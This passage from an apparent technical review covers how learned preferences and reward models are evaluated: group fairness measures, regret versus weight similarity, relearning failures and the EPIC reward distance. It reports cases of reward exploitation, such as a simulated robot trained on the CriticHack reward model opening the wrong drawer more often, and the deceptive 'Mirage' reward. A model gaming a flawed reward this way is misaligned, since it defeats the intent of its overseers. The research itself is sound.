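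The second test used DSP, a dataset of answers written in different styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of three other styles. The single model correctly predicted only 31% of the minority's choices, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it favoured academic and business answers for everyone. Two personalised methods did little better, at 31% and 34%.

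PAFO reached 74.5% accuracy for the minority and 78.7% for the majority, while reweighting reached 72.7% and 76.4%. Reweighting had the smaller gap, but PAFO was more accurate for both groups. Fine-tuning on the minority alone raised its accuracy to 83% but cut the majority's to 49%. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues look for Pareto improvements, which help at least one group without harming another.

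### The direction of errors

User-level error can't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates how much people like something. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, define four measures of unfairness between groups for systems that recommend items such as courses or films. Three of them take the direction of errors into account, while absolute unfairness compares only their size. For each item j, let d_j be the average predicted rating minus the average true rating in a disadvantaged group, and let a_j be the same difference for everyone else. With n items, the measures are

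$$U_{\text{value}}=\frac1n\sum_j|d_j-a_j|, \qquad U_{\text{absolute}}=\frac1n\sum_j\big||d_j|-|a_j|\big|$$

$$U_{\text{under}}=\frac1n\sum_j\big|\max(0,-d_j)-\max(0,-a_j)\big|, \qquad U_{\text{over}}=\frac1n\sum_j\big|\max(0,d_j)-\max(0,a_j)\big|$$

Suppose the company predicts how passengers would rate the back road, with women as the disadvantaged group.

| Error for women, error for men | Value | Absolute | Underestimation | Overestimation |
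|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, +0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2, −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the errors are equally large but have opposite signs, so absolute unfairness doesn't detect the difference. Underestimation matters most when a missed recommendation harms the user, as when a course adviser never suggests computer science to a student who would excel at it. Overestimation matters more when people waste time on suggestions they don't want. The last row shows that levelling down affects these measures too, because they are all 0 when a model is equally wrong about both groups.

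Value unfairness always equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and absolute unfairness can never exceed it. This rules out an example Yao and Huang give, in which absolute unfairness is high and value unfairness may be low. The formulas for all four measures also average the ratings within each group before comparing them. If half the women rate the back road two points above the prediction and half two points below, d is 0 although the model is wrong about all of them. User-level error should therefore be reported alongside these measures.

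Yao and Huang simulated 400 students who rated 300 courses. Women who enjoyed science and men who didn't were rare in the data, and some kinds of student rated some kinds of course more often than others. A standard recommender had a value unfairness of 0.649. Penalising value unfairness during training reduced it to 0.245 and also reduced the squared error from 0.317 to 0.130. On real film ratings, the same penalty reduced value unfairness only from 0.234 to 0.223 and barely changed the error.

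### Equal accuracy or equal scores?

Some of the other fairness definitions from research on classifiers fit preference learning badly. Suppose 70% of the company's female passengers and 30% of its male passengers prefer the back road.

| Definition | What has to be the same for women and men | Does a perfect predictor pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | Share of choices predicted correctly | Yes |
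| Demographic parity | Share predicted to prefer the back road | No |
| Equalized odds | That share among people who do prefer it, and separately among those who don't | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | The prediction for a person and for the same person had she been a man | Not if gender shaped her taste |

Demographic parity would force the company to make mistakes, because predicting that half of each group preferred the back road would be wrong for at least 20% of the women and 20% of the men. Yao and Huang argue that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to group membership, and their simulation supports this. Penalising the difference between the groups' average predictions reduced that difference from 0.362 to 0.251 but raised value unfairness from 0.649 to 0.697. Gowaikar and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model should be equally accurate for all users,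 even though its output should depend on the user.

Equalized odds can detect some biases that equal accuracy misses. Suppose each group had 50 people who prefer the back road and 50 who prefer the motorway, and the company made ten mistakes in each group. If all its mistakes about women were about those who prefer the back road, and all its mistakes about men were about those who prefer the motorway, accuracy would be 90% for both groups, but the company would recognise 80% of the women who prefer the back road and 100% of the men who do. Equalized odds only works when the options mean the same thing in every comparison. In many datasets the order of the two answers is arbitrary, so "prefers the first answer" isn't a meaningful category.

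Papers on reward models also use these names for different quantities. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) defines demographic parity as giving the answers people preferred the same average probability in each group. This is much closer to equal accuracy than to equal predictions, so it doesn't penalise a model for correctly predicting that groups want different things. The paper's equalized odds compares the groups' averages separately for pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. Its counterfactual fairness, which involves no counterfactual, compares the averages among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

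Choi and colleagues trained with these constraints on PRISM and then tested on BBQ, a set of questions that measures reliance on stereotypes. With the parity constraint, the bias score of one small language model, Gemma-2-2b, fell from 14.7 to 6.8 on questions whose context doesn't settle the answer. Its accuracy on them barely changed, from 63.9% to 63.2%. This is evidence of fewer stereotyped answers, but it doesn't show that the model predicts different groups' preferences equally well.

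*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter kind of parity, which requires equal average reward scores across groups. Song and colleagues treated eight academic disciplines as social groups and collected 2,000 paper titles with their abstracts from each. Each prompt asked for an abstract for a given title, and eight reward models scored the real abstract as the answer. Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good in every discipline, so a fair model should give each discipline the same average score.

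All eight models failed, with statistically significant differences between disciplines in each model and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines differing. Song and colleagues also divided each model's largest difference between two disciplines by its average score. The results ranged from 9.8% to 263%, and the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, had the smallest values. Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are also fairer.

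The percentages are weak evidence for that conclusion because the zero point of reward scores is arbitrary. If two disciplines average 10 and 12, the difference is 18% of the mean. Subtracting 9 from every score leaves every preference unchanged but raises the difference to 100% of the mean. A more serious problem is that Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt. A model could add five points to the score of every answer to a physics prompt and still rank those answers the same way. Unequal average scores therefore don't show that a model is worse at predicting what physicists prefer.

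In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. They separately measured how often the models agreed with each group's choices and how much they favoured responses associated with each group. They report significant discrepancies between groups. For people whose preferences rightly differ, agreement is the relevant measure, because a model that favours answers associated with one group may simply reflect what the user wants.

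### A fairness index for groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, summarise inequality between groups in a single number that is higher when groups are more equal. The training is federated: as in *APPA*, the groups don't pool their data. Each group, here a country, sends a central server only scores for how closely the language model's predicted survey answers match its own. For a set X of questions, the fairness index is

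$$\mathrm{FI}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q\in X}\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{CV}_q^2}$$

where CV_q is the coefficient of variation (standard deviation over mean) of the groups' scores on question q.

The server used a plain average of the groups' scores when the index was at least 0.9. Below that, it gave more weight to groups for which the model had performed poorly in the past. The index ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 for a baseline without preference training and reached about 0.99 with the adaptive method for two of the reward measures.

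Small differences between these figures can reflect large differences in spread. For a single question, an index of 0.83 means that the standard deviation is 45% of the mean, while 0.98 means 14% and 0.99 means 10%. The threshold of 0.9 allows up to 33%. Like the Gini coefficient, the index depends on whether it is computed from accuracies or errors. For the three passengers, it is 0.994 for accuracies and 0.667 for errors.

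The index can't show whether the same group always scores lower, because it compares groups within each question before averaging. If one country scores 0.9 and another 0.6 on every question, the index is 0.96. It would still be 0.96 if the two countries alternated between those scores, although both would then average 0.75. Averaging each group's scores over all questions before measuring inequality would distinguish the two cases.

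### The worst-served weights

When one model must serve every possible weight vector, a researcher can look for the weights it serves worst instead of comparing a sample of users. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train a single language model to follow weights in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. If J_w is the vector of the model's average rewards on each objective when it receives the weights w, the preference-weighted return is w·J_w.

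Earlier methods usually draw the training weights from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues found that the best distribution depends on the objectives. For harmlessness and helpfulness, weights near an even split were enough. For humour and helpfulness, the same distribution collapsed the range of trade-offs, and sampling closer to the extremes restored it. Their method, MAESTRO, starts from a uniform distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the weights with the lowest returns. They report the largest improvements in the regions that fixed distributions leave undertrained. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, less than half of what the next most efficient method needed.

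The corresponding score for a finished model is the minimum scalarized return, the lowest value of w·J_w over all weights. The preference gap can be defined as the highest value of w·J_w minus the lowest. Both measures treat each weight vector as a user, so they can reveal a preference that the model serves badly even if few people in a sample hold it.

But a low return doesn't always mean poor service. Suppose the taxi company can offer only the back road, which scores 9 for safety and 6 for comfort, and the motorway, which scores 6 and 5. A passenger who cares only about safety can get 9, but one who cares only about comfort can get at most 6. Even if the company gives both of them their best route, the preference gap is at least 3. Measuring each passenger's regret, which is the best return she could have had minus the return she got, removes this problem. Here the regret is zero for both.

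## Regret: whether similar weights lead to good behaviour

Regret is the true reward a person loses when a system acts on the learned weights ŵ instead of her true weights w*. An error in the weights adds to regret only if it changes what the system does. The plain cosine and the distances between weight vectors don't depend on the available options, so they count every error, including harmless ones. Regret's drawback is that it depends on these options, so an estimate with zero regret for a taxi passenger in one town may have high regret for her in another.

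### Four ways to count lost reward

Let φ* be the features of the option with the highest true reward, and φ̂ the features of the option that ranks highest under ŵ. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe four measures based on these two options. For example, the uniform guess U gives the back road and the motorway the same total, 6.33. Suppose the company breaks the tie by taking the motorway, which is worth 6.4 to the passenger, while the back road is worth 6.9.

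| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Returned reward | w*·φ̂ | 6.4 |
| Relative reward | (w*·φ̂)/(w*·φ*) | 0.928 |
| Absolute regret | w*·φ* − w*·φ̂ | 0.5 |
| Relative regret | 1 − relative reward | 0.072 |

Estimates A and B both choose the back road, so their regret is 0.

Returned reward is hard to interpret alone, because 6.4 might be the highest reward available in the town. Both kinds of regret compare the reward with that of the best option, but each depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Absolute regret doubles if the true weights double, so a researcher who averages it over users has to put the users' weights on a common scale first. Relative regret avoids that problem but depends on where zero is set. If the company added 10 points to every score, the passenger would still lose 0.5 points, but her relative regret would fall from 7.2% to 3.0%. When all rewards are negative,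 as they are when the features are costs, Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio. When rewards can have either sign, the ratio needs a further normalisation.

Regret also depends on how ties are broken. Lazzati and Metelli count the lowest true reward among the options rated best under ŵ, which gives U a regret of 0.5. Choosing between the routes by coin toss would give an average regret of 0.25.

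### The better estimate depends on the options

A gives safety too much weight and comfort too little, and B does the reverse. How much these errors matter depends on the options available, as two small menus show. Both menus include an option that scores (1, 0, 0) on safety, speed and comfort. The alternative scores (0, 0.8, 1.2) on the first menu and (0, 1, 1.2) on the second.

| Weights | First menu: safe option, alternative | Regret | Second menu: safe option, alternative | Regret |
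|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.50, 0.48 | 0 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0 |
| A | 0.60, 0.36 | 0 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.40, 0.66 | 0 |
| U | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.33, 0.73 | 0 |

On the first menu, A chooses correctly and B loses 0.02. The second menu differs only in having a slightly faster alternative, but there A's bias towards safety leads it to choose wrongly and lose 0.04, while B chooses correctly despite its bias against safety. U makes the same choices as B on both menus, so a test with only these options would show no benefit from the data used to learn B's weights.

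Regret also isn't a distance, as Lazzati and Metelli point out. It can be zero for different weights, as it is for A on the first menu, and it can change when the two vectors swap roles. If B were the passenger's true weights and the company acted on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the company would choose the safe option from the first menu, and the regret would be 0.20 instead of 0.02.

### Two theorems about robot paths

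Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same reversal in a motion-planning task. Their robot moves at constant speed along Dubins paths, which are routes for a vehicle that can't turn on the spot, and it can vary its turning radius within limits. The two features, both treated as costs, are path length and the integral of squared jerk, which measures how rough the ride is. The user's true weights are (0.5, 0.5). One estimate, (0.4, 0.6), favours smoothness, and the other, (0.6, 0.4), favours short paths. Because the estimates are symmetric about the true weights, they have the same cosine similarity (0.98) and mean squared error (0.01).

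The two estimates behave very differently. On the way to one goal, the estimate that favours smoothness has a regret of 0.08 and the one that favours short paths has a regret of 0.52. When the goal moves, the regrets become 0.17 and 0, respectively, so a researcher who tested only the first goal would pick the worse estimate for the second.

Two theorems generalise these failures. The first is that the loss in reward can be arbitrarily large for any cosine below 1, however close to 1 it is. The second is that, unless the weights are known perfectly, a high relative reward in the training task, however high, doesn't guarantee a relative reward above zero in every test task.

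### How much can a small angle cost?

The first theorem sounds alarming, but unbounded loss requires unbounded features. To see why, add and subtract ŵ in the definition of regret:

$$w^*\cdot(\varphi^*-\hat\varphi) = (w^*-\hat w)\cdot(\varphi^*-\hat\varphi) \;-\; \hat w\cdot(\hat\varphi-\varphi^*)$$

The option φ̂ scores at least as high as φ* under ŵ, so the quantity subtracted at the end can't be negative. This gives

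$$\text{regret} \le (w^*-\hat w)\cdot(\varphi^*-\hat\varphi)$$

For B on the first menu, the right-hand side is 0.22. Under B, its choice scores 0.20 higher than the correct one, and subtracting this from 0.22 gives the regret of 0.02.

Multiplying ŵ by a positive number doesn't change its choices, so we can rescale it to lie as close to w* as possible. If the angle θ between the vectors is acute, the shortest distance is ‖w*‖ sin θ. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so if D is the largest distance between the features of any two options,

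$$\text{regret} \le \lVert w^*\rVert \,\sin\theta\; D$$

Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, study how to learn an expert's objective from her past decisions. They prove that, for a true vector of length 1 and options at most 1 apart, the worst-case regret is exactly sin θ when the angle θ between the learned and true vectors is acute, and 1 otherwise, so the angle alone can't give a tighter limit.

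If the taxi company scores each feature from 0 to 10, D is at most 17.3. The largest possible regret is a little lower than the bound because the scores fill a cube rather than a ball.

| Estimate | Bound on regret | Largest possible regret | Lowest possible relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| B | 2.43 | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| U | 3.74 | 3.00 | 0.40 |

When features are scores on a fixed scale, a high cosine similarity between the learned and true weights limits regret. The theorem matters more for features that add up over time, such as path length, because their totals can grow with the length of the task.

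When the weights are positive and the features non-negative, relative reward is at least the smallest ratio of true to learned weight divided by the largest such ratio. A's ratios are 0.83 for safety, 1 for speed and 2 for comfort, so its relative reward is at least 0.83/2 = 0.42. In the worst case, B is better than A by relative reward, although A is better by absolute regret. A does worse on relative reward because it halves a small weight, which is also why B has the lower KL divergence.

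The same limit explains the second theorem, which holds even when features are bounded. Estimate Z gives comfort no weight, so one of its ratios is infinite and its limit is zero. In training, Z chooses the back road over the motorway, which is a perfect result. But if a test offered one route scoring (0, 0, 10) and another scoring (0.1, 0, 0), Z would choose the second and get 0.05 instead of 2. This error couldn't show up in training because comfort made no difference to the choice there.

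Regret can jump within the bound after a small change in the estimated weights. Suppose two extreme routes score (0, 10, 10) and (6.7, 0, 0), and are worth 5.0 and 3.35 to the passenger. An estimate of (0.59, 0.3, 0.11) leads to the better route. Estimate A, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), shifts another 0.01 of the weight from comfort to safety and leads to the worse route, for a regret of 1.65. The cosine is 0.984 for the first estimate and 0.981 for A.

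Wilde and Alonso-Mora attribute the weakness of the cosine to jumps like this. They occur when a planner picks from a finite set of paths, as at the boundaries between treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, but also when a robot that can follow any curve is near an obstacle. Many different weights send the robot along the tightest path on one side of the obstacle, but a high enough weight on short paths sends it round the other side. The bound still limits the size of the jumps. If the learned weights are at an angle of 1° from the true ones, no choice between routes scored from 0 to 10 could leave the passenger more than 0.19 worse off.

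### Average regret and three planning problems

Worst cases are rare, and under one assumption the cosine itself gives the average loss. Suppose the options' features are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. An option that is z standard deviations above average along ŵ is, on average, z cos θ standard deviations above average along w*. With any number of options to choose from,

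$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^*\cdot\hat\varphi]-\mathbb{E}[w^*\cdot\varphi]}{\mathbb{E}[w^*\cdot\varphi^*]-\mathbb{E}[w^*\cdot\varphi]} = \cos\theta$$

where φ is an option picked at random. The cosine is therefore the share of the possible gain over random choice that the learned weights achieve: 98% for A, 97% for B and 94% for U. If the features have unequal spreads or are correlated, the covariance-weighted cosine takes its place. With the earlier trade-off between speed and safety, the shares fall to 94%, 93% and 81%.

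Real planning problems don't offer a Gaussian cloud of options, and a single task isn't an average. Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured how well the cosine predicts relative reward in three of them:

- A mobile robot follows Dubins paths, with features for path length, jerk and closeness to people.
- A simulated car shares a road with another vehicle, with four features that include keeping its speed and staying in its lane.
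- A robot arm serves drinks, with eight features that describe the choice of drink and how the arm moves over a plate and a stove.

They drew 100 weight vectors at random from the unit cube, picked some as users' true weights, and treated all 100 as possible estimates, without any learning. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 combinations of a user and a task, and calculated the Pearson correlation across estimates for each combination. They did the same for relative reward in a training task and in test tasks. The table gives the mean correlations, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

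| Problem | Cosine and relative reward | Relative reward in training and in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins paths | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither kind of measure reliably shows how well a robot has adapted to its user. The wide variation between tasks supports this conclusion, since the relation between cosine and reward was nearly linear in some tasks and almost absent in others.

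A low correlation between cosine and reward doesn't always mean that people lost much reward. In some tasks, almost every estimate with a cosine above 0.5 earned close to the maximum, so there was little variation for the cosine to predict. Other tasks are more worrying because estimates with cosines of about 0.95 had a relative reward below 0.25. However, the plots rescale relative reward, so this may not mean that the user lost three quarters of the reward.

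The estimates were also random vectors, most of them much further from the true weights than A is. The correlations therefore come mostly from poor estimates and give little evidence about whether a rise in similarity from 0.98 to 0.99 late in learning is worthwhile. The study also used the plain cosine, and a covariance-weighted version might have predicted reward better.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe the link between training and test reward as weak for driving. The amounts of reward were weakly related, but their rankings agreed more closely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.76. A test on driving could therefore often show which estimate was better, but not by how much. For Dubins paths, the Spearman correlation was only 0.45.

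The obvious remedy is to measure regret on several test tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest choosing some of them adversarially, by looking for tasks where an estimate does worst. They don't work out which features make the problem severe, and they acknowledge that their planning problems are fairly simple.

### What regret leaves out

Calculating regret requires finding the best option under ŵ and the best under w*. This is easy for two taxi routes but can be impossible for a robot with a long task. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the learned and true rewards rank trajectories instead of using this kind of test, because training any policy in its environments takes substantial resources and finding an optimal one is intractable.

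When the optimiser is imperfect, regret mixes its failures with those of the weights. If the option it returns falls short of the best under ŵ by up to ε, the bound becomes

$$\text{regret} \le (w^*-\hat w)\cdot(\varphi^*-\hat\varphi) + \varepsilon$$

Regret includes the planner's errors as well as errors in the weights. A route planner with perfect weights that missed the best route by 0.3 points would still have a regret of 0.3. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues raise this objection in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), and add that testing a trained policy provides evidence only about the test environment. *STARC* (2023) makes a similar case, and both papers propose measuring distances between whole reward functions instead.

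One partial remedy is to train a second policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and budget, and report the difference in true reward between the two policies. Some of the error from imperfect optimisation then cancels, though not always, because the true reward can be harder to optimise than the learned one.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give an example with one excellent answer worth 1, one mediocre answer worth 0.8, and many bad answers worth −1. If the model initially produces the mediocre answer much more often than the excellent one, training on these true rewards makes it concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall there. If the reward for the mediocre answer is wrongly set to −1, the model moves straight to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under the true reward can be arbitrarily long, though only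 for a simplified setting with exact gradients. After a fixed amount of training, a wrong reward can therefore leave less regret than the right one.

### Relearning failures

Researchers often train a policy and a reward model together. The policy produces behaviour for people to compare, their answers are used to update the reward model, and the policy trains on the new rewards. Even if that policy has low regret, a new policy trained on the same reward model may not. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the finished reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch, and scoring that policy with the true reward. They called the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner.

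Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and 2,000 synthetic comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model. They varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. When the samplers trained longer, they earned more true reward, but the relearners earned less.

The comparisons suggest that this happens because a well-trained sampler runs well nearly all the time, so the reward model is trained on few examples of poor running or of the transition from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the model therefore guides a beginner badly. In a small grid world, by contrast, longer training had no clear effect on the relearners.

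A second grid world had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The sampler rarely entered the outer room, so the comparisons gave little information about it, and the neural network sometimes gave places there a high reward by mistake. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with close to zero reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The averaging barely affected the samplers, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

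The environments were simple, and the reward models were neural networks rather than weight vectors. The true reward in HalfCheetah needs only two weights, one for forward speed and one for effort. A learner given those two features couldn't have assigned a high reward to one corner of a room, but it could still get the weight wrong for any feature that hardly varied in training.

### Accurate reward models that train worse behaviour

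Results from 2025 and 2026 show that the gap between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting behaviour persists in larger systems. These studies also use neural networks as reward models, and most of their tests measure accuracy on choices instead of distance from w*. A reward model learns from one collection of outputs, but optimisation searches for high-scoring outputs that may be unlike any in that collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that good predictions on the original outputs don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a shift in distribution that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. It retrains the reward model during optimisation, giving more weight to examples that the current policy is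 more likely to produce, and this improved results in summarisation and chatbot training.

Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models, strongly predicted results in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. When the reward model was used to train the language model, the result also depended on whether the two came from the same family of models. How far each method moves from the language model's original outputs may explain this difference.

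Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the true rewards. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward from training was below 0.4 for every language model, and in some settings it was negative. They also tried a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes about answers the reward model scores below the language model's current average, since training tends to make those answers rarer anyway. This version usually predicted the gains better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

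A robot experiment shows how a reward model can pass the usual checks and still lead to the wrong behaviour. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three, using a reward model called Robometer that scores camera images. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were clumsy attempts that got nowhere. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

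| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on true task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

On a physical robot, training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. Success also rose, so a researcher who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase in these failures.

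Luo and colleagues explain the result with the rule that, under gentle optimisation, a type of behaviour becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the behaviour it could replace. Before training, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, almost as much as successes (0.64) and far above the overall average of 0.32. Researchers can apply the rule before training because it depends only on the initial policy's behaviour. It was right in all nine of their studies, seven of which they predicted in advance. In one cube-stacking task they flagged using the rule, stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

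The regret here depends on what the true reward includes. If only success counts, the policy trained on Robometer does 3.7 percentage points worse than the one trained on true completion, a difference that could be due to chance. If opening the wrong drawer is as bad as opening the right one is good, the gap is about 13 points.

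## Distances between whole reward functions

The cosine and the distances between weight vectors are meaningful only if both vectors apply to the same features. Suppose a passenger's weights are for safety, speed and comfort, while a rival taxi company scores routes by accident rate, minutes and number of bends. Comparing the two vectors entry by entry would be meaningless because their entries refer to different features. Neural networks are even harder to compare this way, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections reorders the parameters without changing any output.

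A researcher can still compare the rewards that two models give to the same event. In reinforcement learning, the event is a transition (s, a, s′), in which an agent in state s takes action a and ends up in state s′. A useful distance has to ignore differences that never affect behaviour, so subtracting one model's rewards from the other's isn't enough. *STARC* notes that multiplying every reward by a large number moves a function far from the original without changing its preferences, and that two functions with tiny rewards of opposite sign are close together even though their preferences are opposite.

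### Different rewards, same behaviour

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is one such difference, as it was for weight vectors. A taxi that maximises ten times the passenger's reward takes the same routes as one that maximises the reward itself.

Potential shaping is less obvious. It starts from a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

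Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a taxi can drive between the town and the airport or stay where it is, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the airport. Let γ be 0.5, and let the potential be 0 in town and 4 at the airport.

| Transition | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town to town | 0 | 0 | 0 |
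| Town to airport | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Airport to town | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Airport to airport | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The extra terms in the shaped reward cancel over time, although they seem to penalise staying at the airport. A taxi that drives there and stays gains 2 on the first step, then loses 2 on every later step, which after discounting comes to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A taxi that drives there and straight back gains 2, then loses 4, which after discounting is 0.5×4 = 2. In general, the discounted shaping terms of an endless journey add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so their total doesn't depend on what the taxi does.

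Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies (rules for choosing actions) in every environment. They also proved that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward in some environment. Gleave and colleagues therefore call two reward functions equivalent if scaling and shaping can turn one into the other.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping when the task never ends. When the agent can decide how long the task lasts, the constant can change which behavior is best. For example, giving a taxi driver an extra point for every minute of a ride would encourage detours.

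Equivalent reward functions should be at distance zero from each other, but an ordinary metric allows this only for identical functions. Researchers therefore use a pseudometric, which is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality but can be zero for two different functions. The triangle inequality is useful when querying the true reward takes a lot of resources. A benchmark's designers can build a substitute once, within a distance ε of the true reward. Any learned reward is then at most ε further from the true reward than from the substitute.

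### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2020. They believe it was the first quantitative way to evaluate a reward function without training a policy.

The first step is to canonicalise each reward function, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same for every shaped variant:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

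Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s, with a random action A and a random next state S′. In the overall average, m̄, the starting state S is also random and is independent of S′. Raising the potential of s lowers m(s) and the original reward by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) from the original reward removes the effect. The term for s′ likewise removes the effect of the potential of s′, and the last term removes any constant.

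In the taxi example, with both places equally likely, the average shaped reward is 1.5 for leaving the town, −2.5 for leaving the airport and −0.5 overall. The shaped reward for driving from town to airport becomes 3 + 0.5×(−2.5) − 1.5 − 0.5×(−0.5) = 0.5. The true reward gives 1 + 0.5×0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5×0.5, which is also 0.5. The other three transitions match too.

Next, the researcher picks a coverage distribution, which says how often each transition counts, and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of canonical rewards. EPIC is the Pearson distance:

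$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

D is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the example, D is 0. Without canonicalisation, the correlation would be 0.6 and the distance 0.45, even though the two rewards lead to the same behaviour.

When both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, EPIC reduces to a measure of the weights. Canonicalisation is linear, so C(w·φ) = w·C(φ), and ρ is the covariance-weighted cosine calculated from the canonicalised features. If there is no shaping to remove and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, ρ is the plain cosine of the angle θ between the vectors, and

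$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}} = \sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

The table gives this distance from the passenger's true weights, and what it becomes if speed and safety have a correlation of −0.8.

| Estimate | Independent features | Speed–safety trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.098 | 0.172 |
| B | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| U | 0.178 | 0.306 |

For small angles, D is about θ/2, so progress near the true weights is easier to see on a plot of D than on a plot of cosines. Under the earlier Gaussian assumption, the share of wrong predictions is about 0.64D.

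### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits regret. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, π* and π̂ the best policies for each, and G the total discounted true reward of a policy. Then

$$G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R)$$

‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward. At any time step, a transition can be at most K times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution. The bound applies even in environments the researcher hasn't tested, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions the two policies would make there.

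The bound is very loose. If every true reward is either r or −r, the returns of two policies can differ by at most 2r/(1−γ), and the bound exceeds this maximum once the distance is above 1/(8K). With two places, two actions and uniform coverage, a taxi that always makes the same transition gives K = 8, which puts the threshold at 0.016. The theorem is more useful as a guarantee that regret approaches zero as the distance does.

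EPIC can detect differences between reward functions that a test of behaviour misses. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, set in a small grid world, two reward functions called Path and Cliff lead to the same best route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.27, but a researcher who only watched an agent in the slip-free world could conclude that they were equivalent.

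Their main experiment used PointMaze, in which an agent steers around a wall to a goal. They used three methods to learn rewards from synthetic data, measured each reward's distance from the true one, and trained new policies on it. The first method fits reward labels directly, and the second learns from comparisons. The third, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns from demonstrations while training a policy alongside the reward. They also wrote a deceptive reward, Mirage, which matches the true one except near a remote spot where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Returns closer to zero are better.

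| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, maze with moved wall |
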